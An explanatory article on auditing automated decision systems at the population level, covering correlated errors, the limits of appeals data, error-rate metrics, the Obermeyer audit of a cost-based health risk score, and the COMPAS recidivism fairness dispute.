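# Population-level auditing of automated decisions: finding systematic errors that no single case reveals

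## Why checking decisions one at a time misses an error they share

Population-level auditing means examining many decisions together to find errors that show only in their pattern. It applies to any system that repeatedly answers the same kind of question, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, whether an insurer will pay for a scan, or which applicants an employer calls to interview. Software now makes or recommends many of these decisions. Some programs apply rules that officials wrote, and others apply a statistical model fitted to past records.

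Every automated decision system makes mistakes, and many are unrelated, such as when a document goes missing or someone's circumstances do not fit the form. A systematic error is one that the system repeats in the same direction across many similar cases. For example, a lender's model might slightly overstate the risk of everyone who has recently moved house. Each refusal would come with a usually sensible reason, and the lender would have refused some of the movers anyway, so someone reading the refusals one at a time would have no cause to suspect the model. Appeals, complaints and most internal checks review decisions in this way.

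### What a reviewer of one file can establish

A reviewer reading a single file can check whether the decision followed the rules and whether the facts are right. Both checks matter more when software is involved. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated assessment of how much home care sick people needed. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Anyone who read the file with the claimant present would have seen that the entry was absurd. The chapter also warns that programmers can mistranslate a written policy into code, which a reviewer can catch by comparing the decision with the policy.

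A single case can't show whether similar people were treated differently, because that requires comparing it with other people's cases. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the same textbook, describes an experiment in which the researchers Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers went in pairs that differed in race or gender but matched in age, education, clothing and script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did, a difference that no buyer could have seen from his own negotiation alone.

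A single case also cannot show that a plausible judgement is wrong too often. If a model puts the risk of default at 80% and the borrower repays, that does not prove the model wrong, since one in five borrowers at that level of risk should repay. To check the 80% figure, an auditor has to compare it with the default rate among many borrowers with the same score.

### A fault hidden among ordinary mistakes

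A hypothetical benefits agency uses software to read 100,000 claims and flag those that seem to contain an overpayment. Investigators later determine which claims actually contained one. The software normally gets 4% of claims wrong, so it would make 4,000 mistakes, including 400 among the 10,000 claimants who are seasonal workers. But it gives slightly too much weight to irregular income. This raises the seasonal workers' error rate by two percentage points, so they suffer 600 mistakes instead of 400.

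A reviewer who opens one of the 600 files may well find a claimant whose income really did fluctuate and a flag that an experienced clerk might also have raised. Of these 600 mistakes, 400 would have happened without the fault, and nothing in the paperwork distinguishes them from the 200 it caused. The fault is also hard to see in the agency's overall error rate, which has risen from 4.0% to 4.2%.

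Reading a few more files does not help much. In 100 seasonal workers' files, the reviewer should expect six mistakes instead of the normal four, but chance moves that count by about two in either direction. Across all 10,000 files, there are 200 more mistakes than normal, and chance moves the count by only about 20.

### Why shared errors do not average out

That last figure assumes that the mistakes are independent, so that one wrong decision makes the next no more likely. Errors with a common cause break the assumption. Count each wrong decision as 1 and each right one as 0, and write σ² for the variance of a single result and ρ for the correlation between any two. The sum of n results then has n variance terms of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariance terms of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

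(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The second bracket equals 1 when ρ is zero, so the variance approaches zero as n grows. But if ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many decisions the auditor adds.

Statisticians call the second bracket the design effect. It arises in trials that assign whole schools or hospitals to a treatment, because pupils in one school resemble one another. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, calculate its effect for a correlation of 0.01. The true standard error is about 1.04 times the naive one with 10 people in each cluster, 1.41 times with 100, and 3.31 times with 1,000. At the same correlation, the bracket is 100.99 for n = 10,000, so a sample of that size gives only as much information as about 99 independent decisions. A sample of 1,000 already gives as much as 91. However large the sample, it can't give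 more information than 1/ρ independent decisions, which here is 100.

A correlation of 0.01 is low for such trials. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0.00 and 0.20. In the benefits example, though, a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a shared cause that typically moves the group's error rate up or down by about two percentage points from one year or software version to the next, which is as large as the fault itself. The number of mistakes among 10,000 seasonal workers then typically varies by nearly 200 instead of 20.

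A large caseload does not protect an agency from a shared error. Over 10,000 cases, the number of independent mistakes will be close to the expected number, but a shared error does not average out. Although the 600 mistakes did happen that year, they are weaker evidence that seasonal workers have a lasting problem, because a temporary shared cause could have produced a similar excess. More files from the same year will not settle this, but files from other years, offices or versions of the software might.

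A second opinion helps only if the second reviewer makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge.

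Human reviewers may not judge independently of the system they oversee. In an experiment with human-resources and banking professionals, the European Commission (2025) found that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI system's advice whether or not its makers had programmed it to be fair.

When hiring models share a bias, it can be too small to detect in any single choice between two qualified candidates. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between two candidates for a vacancy, 121,600 times per model, while varying signals of one candidate's age, race and gender. They compared each model with its version from before post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. The post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. The share of applicants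 whom the models consistently rejected also rose, from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the increased agreement probably came from the models' closer attention to skills and degrees, so not all of the rise is bias. But the share consistently rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, a difference that Bone and colleagues attribute mainly to age.

### Appeals and complaints

An organisation that relies on people to report wrong decisions may miss many of them, because those affected may not appeal. In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older and disabled people, require advance approval for many treatments, and insurers now use AI in some of these reviews. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that the plans wholly or partly refused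 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

The second figure covers only about 470,000 appeals, so it is not the error rate for all refusals. Some 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the unchallenged ones deserved reversal, to about 98%, if all of them did. The appeals cannot narrow that range, because people choose whether to appeal, and those with a strong case or a persistent doctor are presumably more likely to do so. Some reversals may not indicate an error either, because, as KFF points out, the first request may only have lacked a document.

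Differences in appeal rates also make organisations hard to compare. The share of refusals that people appealed ran from 1.6% at one insurer to 19.9% at another, a gap that could hide any real difference in the quality of decisions. Published figures often leave out what an auditor would need to correct for this. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that new federal rules do not require insurers to publish the number of appeals or to break the results down by type of treatment, so a fault confined to one treatment would be hidden in the average. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) also leaves a gap. It reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed, but gives no corresponding figure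 for the decisions that nobody appealed.

Appeals can even make matters worse. An essay in Psyche describes a hypothetical exam-grading system in which mostly wealthy parents contest low grades that their children deserved. If fallible human reviewers grant these appeals, the number of wrong grades goes up.

Judges who hear many appeals sometimes notice a pattern. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* argues that American federal judges use the stream of disability and immigration cases for "problem-oriented oversight" that goes beyond the single claimant. This is an advantage of appeals, and it arises because one judge sees many files, but those are only the files that claimants chose to send. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, objects more broadly that correcting individual errors cannot govern a system whose important choices are made before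 any individual case.

*Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray, The Regulatory Review, 2022) notes that a federal advisory body urged American agencies to adopt statistical quality assurance in 1973 and again in 2021, when it included random sampling as an option. A random sample gives every decision a known chance of selection, including those that nobody contested, so it can provide an estimate of the error rate that appeals cannot.

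Checking decisions one at a time is a poor way to find the people harmed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a test in which reading a random 5% of decisions found 6% of the harmed candidates. Reading the 5% that ranked highest on a counterfactual measure of bias found 55%. This measure is based on what the system would have decided if the candidate had been different, and someone has to compute it for every decision before the reading can start.

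### Counting the errors

Auditors need separate names for different kinds of mistakes, because an overall error rate can hide which kind has grown. The example below uses the same 10,000 seasonal workers, this time with the fault in place.

| | Overpayment | No overpayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 400 | 2,200 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 7,600 | 7,800 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

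The base rate is the share of the group who experience the predicted event: 2,000 of 10,000, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the event whom the system flagged, 400 of 8,000, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the event whom the system missed, 200 of 2,000, or 10%. If all 200 extra mistakes are false flags, the false positive rate would have been 2.5% without the fault. In that case, the fault doubled an honest seasonal worker's chance of a false flag while raising the overall error rate by half.

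Software is calibrated when the risks it predicts match the observed frequencies. Suppose it gives flagged claims an average overpayment risk of 90%. Without the fault, that would be right for seasonal workers, since 1,800 of their 2,000 flagged claims would contain an overpayment. The fault raises the number of flagged claims to 2,200, but still only 1,800 contain an overpayment, so the observed frequency is 82% and the software is miscalibrated for this group.

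A false alarm is a signal raised when nothing is wrong with the system, and statistical power is the probability that a test detects an error of a stated size if it exists. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares an audit to a trial in which the system is presumed to meet the standard, and whoever disputes this bears the burden of proof. The auditor's threshold for raising the alarm determines how often the audit gives a false alarm and how often it misses a real error. If an auditor reads 100 seasonal workers' files and raises the alarm at eight or more mistakes, the chance of a false alarm is just under 5%, but the power to detect the two-point fault is only about 25%, assuming the mistakes are independent. Auditors should therefore work out beforehand how many files they need to read.

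### Four tools

An outcome audit compares what a system predicted or decided with what later happened. The auditor needs the predictions, saved when they were made, and a label for each person, meaning the recorded outcome. The label has to measure what matters, and it may take months or years to become available. Sometimes labels exist only for people who received a particular decision, a problem known as selective labels.

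A disparity test is a statistical comparison of decisions or errors between groups of people. The auditor needs each person's group and result, and also the labels if the test compares errors. Researchers can also create the cases to compare, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did when they sent American employers pairs of fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. *Testing discrimination in practice* cautions that no single criterion settles whether a system is fair, and that passing one test does not certify that it is.

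Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its accuracy, or in how inputs relate to outcomes. To detect it, an auditor compares recent cases with an earlier reference period, so the records need dates. The auditor can see a change in the inputs immediately, such as a sudden rise in the number of self-employed claimants, but must wait for the labels to detect a fall in accuracy.

A control chart plots a statistic of the process, such as weekly errors, over time and triggers an investigation when the line crosses a limit. It needs cases in time order and a sound estimate of the normal rate. One version, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small deviations until a sustained shift becomes visible. A tighter limit catches a fault sooner but produces more false alarms for investigators to check.

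## A health risk score: comparing scores with patients' actual health

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra primary-care appointments and the attention of dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so they use software to identify who needs one most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the largest products by comparing its scores with patients' health over the following year. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

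The score nevertheless predicted medical spending accurately, so an auditor who compared it only with spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

### The records behind the audit

Outside researchers can rarely see what goes into a commercial model or what its makers built it to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues could see both, along with the scores, because they worked with a large academic hospital that used the software. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, all with health insurance. Most patients appeared in more than one year, which gave 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients.

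The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave the patient's doctor some background information and asked whether the patient might benefit.

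### Comparing patients with the same score

The auditors began by grouping patients by score. They then needed a measure of health other than the one the software predicted, and they chose the number of chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, that were active in the year after the claims. Within each group, they compared the averages for Black and white patients. If H is health and R is the score, a score that means the same thing for both groups satisfies

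E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Comparing scores with patients' actual health tests calibration by group, with health as the outcome. The score failed this test. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8.

Black patients were sicker on average than white patients, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, so they should have received more of the places. They accounted for about 12% of patient-years but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. About 4.5% of Black patient-years were above it, compared with 2.8% of white ones. These selection rates alone might suggest that the software favoured Black patients. Comparing people at the same score shows whether Black patients received enough places given how sick they were.

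A diagnosis appears in the records only if a doctor has made it, so the auditors also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that gaps of this size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively. Black patients also had more severe kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

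The programme could have distorted these comparisons. If it quickly improved the health of the people it enrolled, their later health would not show how ill they would have been without it. The auditors ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

An audit like this can find a large gap without an enormous sample. If the number of conditions among patients with the same score has an assumed standard deviation of 2.5, about 100 Black and 100 white patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one condition, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a gap a quarter as large would require 16 times as many patients, or about 1,600 in each group. The hospital had about 530 Black patient-years above the automatic cut-off, so an audit there would probably have missed the smaller gap in that range of scores. The auditors' confidence intervals allowed for repeated records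 of the same person.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to see how the gap affected access to the programme. They compared white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The swaps raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

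### Following the gap to its cause

The software was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in the coming year. When the auditors repeated their comparison with cost as the outcome, most of the gap disappeared. At the median score, annual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore roughly calibrated for cost in both groups.

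Next, the auditors compared the costs of equally sick people. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

The study does not establish how much each possible cause contributed to this difference. Insurance does not remove every barrier to care, and Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare may keep poorer patients away from the doctor. They also point to distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

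Whatever the causes, the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, and the software correctly predicted that this would continue. The error was treating predicted spending as a measure of need.

### A worked example

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a white patient but $1,600 for a Black patient, who gets less care for it. The software predicts everyone's spending perfectly, and the programme accepts anyone with predicted spending of at least $8,000. There are 100 white and 100 Black patients at each level of illness.

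| Chronic conditions | White patients: predicted and actual cost | Accepted? | Black patients: predicted and actual cost | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | No | $4,800 | No |
| 4 | $8,000 | Yes | $6,400 | No |
| 5 | $10,000 | Yes | $8,000 | Yes |
| 6 | $12,000 | Yes | $9,600 | Yes |

An auditor who checks these predictions against actual costs will find no errors in either group. But a white patient with a score of $8,000 has four conditions, and a Black patient with that score has five. The programme accepts 300 white and 200 Black patients, although the two groups are equally ill. It turns away 100 Black patients with four conditions but accepts every white patient with four.

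More data or a better method would not remove the difference in health between the two groups at the same score, because it can only bring the score closer to cost. If one condition costs k per year in a group and the score R predicts cost correctly, patients in that group with score R have R/k conditions on average. At every score, the group with a yearly cost of 1,600 per condition therefore has 2,000/1,600, or 1.25, times as many conditions on average as the group with a cost of 2,000.

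The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide by Obermeyer and colleagues, calls this problem "label choice bias". In a passage quoted by *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the guide describes it as a mismatch between the ideal target and the proxy that an algorithm predicts. The same mismatch can arise outside medicine. For example, software that predicts recorded crime also reflects where the police have looked for crime, and the American tax agency had to choose what its audit-selection models should predict.

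The problem seems to extend beyond one hospital. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) trained models on a nationally representative American survey and found that those using medical expense as a proxy for health inherited a racial bias.

### Training on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same method and excluded race, but each was trained to predict a different label: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

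| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, while the models' predictive performance changed much less. Patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as those selected by the model trained on total cost. A hospital that mainly wanted to prevent expensive emergencies would therefore have given up little by using a model trained on health instead of total cost.

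The 26.7% in this table is a more realistic guide to what a new label could achieve than the 46.5% from the simulation. The simulation swapped patients according to how many conditions they turned out to have, which no model can know in advance. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share to 46.5%, but none of the retrained models came near that figure.

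Some organisations have only cost data to train on. The *Playbook* warns that a model with a biased proxy as its target will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include". *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) qualifies this. It used data released by Obermeyer and colleagues to train simple and complex models to predict future cost, then tested how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Leaving out some predictors could make the selection both more accurate and more equitable. One likely reason is that some inputs reflect who gets care more than who is ill. Choosing inputs carefully can reduce the damage from a biased proxy, but checking whether it has worked still requires a measure of health.

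### The manufacturer's response

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the sample, predictors and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health, which the test measured. The company could still close much of the gap in its scores without rebuilding the model, but the test did not measure whether any patients later received better care.

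The paper did not name the company, but Government Technology identified the product as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, asking the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or to stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that UnitedHealth welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but that did not answer the researchers' objection to using cost as a measure of need.

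Optum, the UnitedHealth business behind the product, made a stronger objection. In a news report in the AI Incident Database, it called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because the cost model was only one of the things meant to guide selection, along with "the doctor's expertise".

The hospital's records allow a test of that argument. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had randomly chosen the same number of patients at each score level, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors, who see patients one at a time, therefore corrected only a small part of the bias.

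### Cost-based scores in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public count of how many hospitals and insurers still use cost to choose patients for extra care. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He added that many developers sold predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". A buyer who relied on that description would have no obvious reason to ask for an algorithm that predicts something other than cost.

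California no longer relies on cost alone to assess risk in Medi-Cal, its public insurance for people on low incomes. The California Welfare and Institutions Code requires algorithms that assess members' risk to consider "disease burden relative to utilization" and risk factors "beyond cost and historical utilization". The state now calculates a risk level for every member each month. According to the California Department of Health Care Services' *RSST Transparency Document* (2025), the system is meant to identify people at risk of poor outcomes and people who may be underusing essential services. It can therefore flag someone because they rarely see a doctor, whereas a cost model would tend to give that person a low score.

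The government also still relies heavily on expected cost to set payments to Medicare Advantage plans. In *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) explain that these payments depend on members' demographics and past diagnoses, and propose two ways of making the formula fairer to minority groups. Predicting cost makes more sense here, because the formula sets a payment. But a formula that simply reproduces past spending can perpetuate the effects of unequal access to care.

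### Which measure of need to use

A gap between risk scores and an independent measure of health does not show which measure is right. A count of chronic conditions, for example, gives well-controlled high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. It also measures illness, while the hospital wants to find the patients the programme would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients are also the ones who would benefit most. Testing that assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

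Diagnoses can also understate illness among people who see doctors less often. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimates risk in every racial group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. In *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), 2.6% of non-white participants had blood sugar in the diabetic range but no recorded diagnosis, compared with 0.7% of white participants. If the hospital's records had similar omissions, the true gap in chronic conditions was larger than the one the auditors found.

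*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals adopt it, requires a measure of need to be independent of the training label, defensible by a clinician, and drawn from outside the data that feed the model. By that standard, laboratory results are better evidence here than the count of medical conditions, because the software already used diagnoses from insurance claims. But laboratory results exist only for patients who have been tested. If no available measure meets all three requirements, *RISED* treats the audit as a reason to find a better one and does not count the result as a failure.

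More than one measure may pass such checks. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose a system's objective, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the social goal, while leaving the policy decision to others. A hospital that wants to prevent emergencies could reasonably train its model on avoidable cost, which in the experiment would have made the highest-risk group 21.0% Black. One that wants to help the sickest patients could choose chronic conditions, which would have raised the share to 26.7%.

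## The COMPAS recidivism score: which difference between groups counts

Even auditors who agree on a label can disagree about how to compare groups. Many American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such product, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, analysed the same scores and concluded that they were fair. They used different measures of fairness, and when base rates differ between the groups, software that is fair by one measure will generally be unfair by the other.

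### ProPublica's audit

COMPAS uses a defendant's answers to a questionnaire to produce a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Reporters matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in 3.75%.

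ProPublica counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period that Northpointe's guide gives for the score. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. To calculate error rates, the reporters treated a medium or high score as a flag. They had two years of information on 7,214 people, including 6,150 who were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
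|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged but arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people arrested again | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. The 21-point gap in false positive rates has a margin of error of about three points, so chance does not explain it. A gap also appears with a stricter cut-off. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants.

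The reporters made a mistake in preparing the data. They dropped people they could not follow for two years, unless those people had already been arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake inflated the share of flagged people who reoffended, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

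### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. The company argued that the useful measure was how often flagged people reoffend, because a judge who sees a score does not yet know whether the defendant will. This share, called the positive predictive value (PPV), was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. On this view, one should expect unequal error rates when an unbiased score is applied to groups with different levels of risk. ProPublica called that argument "true, but not the whole story". Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* also rejected the charge that the reporters had ignored base rates. Their statistical model had adjusted for later arrests, as well as earlier crimes, age and sex, and Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

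The evidence that the two PPVs are equal is weaker than it looks. The four-point difference is about as large as its margin of error, and a sample of this size had only about an even chance of detecting a real difference that large. An auditor would need about 2,500 flagged people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The same chance of detecting the much larger gap in false positive rates would require only about 75 people in each group who did not reoffend.

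Courts kept using the scores despite the dispute. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica published its findings, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing (*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Why both sides could be right

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. If FNR is the false negative rate, the software correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

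FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The table below shows two groups of 3,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35.

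| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Correct flags | 975 | 780 |
| False flags | 650 | 520 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43.3% | 28.9% |

A developer could equalise the error rates instead. If the software falsely flagged only 28.9% of the first group and still flagged 975 reoffenders, 69% of the flagged people in that group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second. A judge would then have reason to take a flag more seriously for someone in the first group, which is the kind of difference Northpointe wanted to avoid.

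Chouldechova also calculated that, to equalise the false positive rates in Broward County while keeping the PPVs equal, the software would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a cut-off. Unless a score predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, it cannot be calibrated in both groups and also give the same average to reoffenders in both groups and the same average to non-reoffenders in both groups.

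The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its reoffenders and x the average score of its non-reoffenders. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). The result also applies to risk estimates made by people. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

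Neither result determines how large the gap in error rates has to be. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studied alternatives to RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalonia's prisons use. The researchers cut the largest difference in error rates between any two subgroups to 5% by searching among models that performed within 1% of the best one on the training objective. Chouldechova's identity still applies to such a model, so its PPVs will generally differ between groups if base rates do.

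### How selection rates and success rates mislead

An auditor often has no scores, only a record of what people or software decided. A benchmark test compares selection rates, such as the share of loan applicants a bank approves in each group. Auditors usually adjust for relevant differences between the groups, but they rarely know everything the bank knew. An outcome test compares success rates among the people selected. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may have accepted only exceptionally reliable Black applicants.

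Both tests can find discrimination where there is none. Suppose a bank correctly estimates every applicant's chance of repaying and approves everyone with a chance of at least 50%.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 20 | Approve |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | Approve |
| 30% | 20 | 40 | Refuse |

The bank holds everyone to the same standard. It approves 80 people in group A and 60 in group B, so an unadjusted benchmark test wrongly suggests discrimination against group B. Of those approved, 60 of the 80 in group A repay (75%), compared with 42 of the 60 in group B (70%), so an outcome test wrongly suggests discrimination against group A.

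The outcome test goes wrong because it uses the average borrower to judge a standard that matters only for borrowers near the cut-off. Group A's average is higher because more of its members are far above the cut-off. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The benchmark test goes wrong because fewer people in group B meet the standard.

### Combining the two tests

*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) proposes requiring both tests to agree. Its robust outcome test finds discrimination against a group only if the bank approves that group's members less often and the approved members repay more often. In the example, the tests point in opposite directions, so the combined result is inconclusive. If the bank instead required a 70% chance of repayment only for group B, it would approve only 20 people in that group, and 90% of them would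 repay. Both tests would then correctly indicate discrimination against group B.

Gaebler and Goel define discrimination as applying different thresholds to different groups, whether or not anyone intends it. They prove that the combined test is correct under the main assumption that, as the estimated chance of success rises, one group's share of applicants either never falls or never rises. In the example, group B's share falls from 67% among applicants with the lowest chance of repaying to 50% and then 33% as that chance rises.

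Under this assumption, one group's applicants tend to be better risks. If the bank used the same threshold for both groups, it would approve that group at least as often as the other, and that group's borrowers would repay at least as often. Now suppose the bank approves group B less often, yet group B's borrowers repay more often. If group B's applicants tend to be worse risks, only a stricter threshold can explain the group's higher repayment rate. If they tend to be better risks, only a stricter threshold can explain its lower approval rate.

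The assumption can fail when a bank knows much more about one group than another. Suppose it can tell that half of group C have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 30% chance, but knows so little about group D that it gives everyone in it a 60% chance. With a 50% threshold for both groups, it approves half of group C, of whom 90% repay, and all of group D, of whom 60% repay. The combined test would wrongly find discrimination against group C.

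Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption using data on loans, police searches, law school admissions and COMPAS scores, and found that it held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with many different thresholds. The combined test was nearly always right when it found discrimination, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the wrong group.

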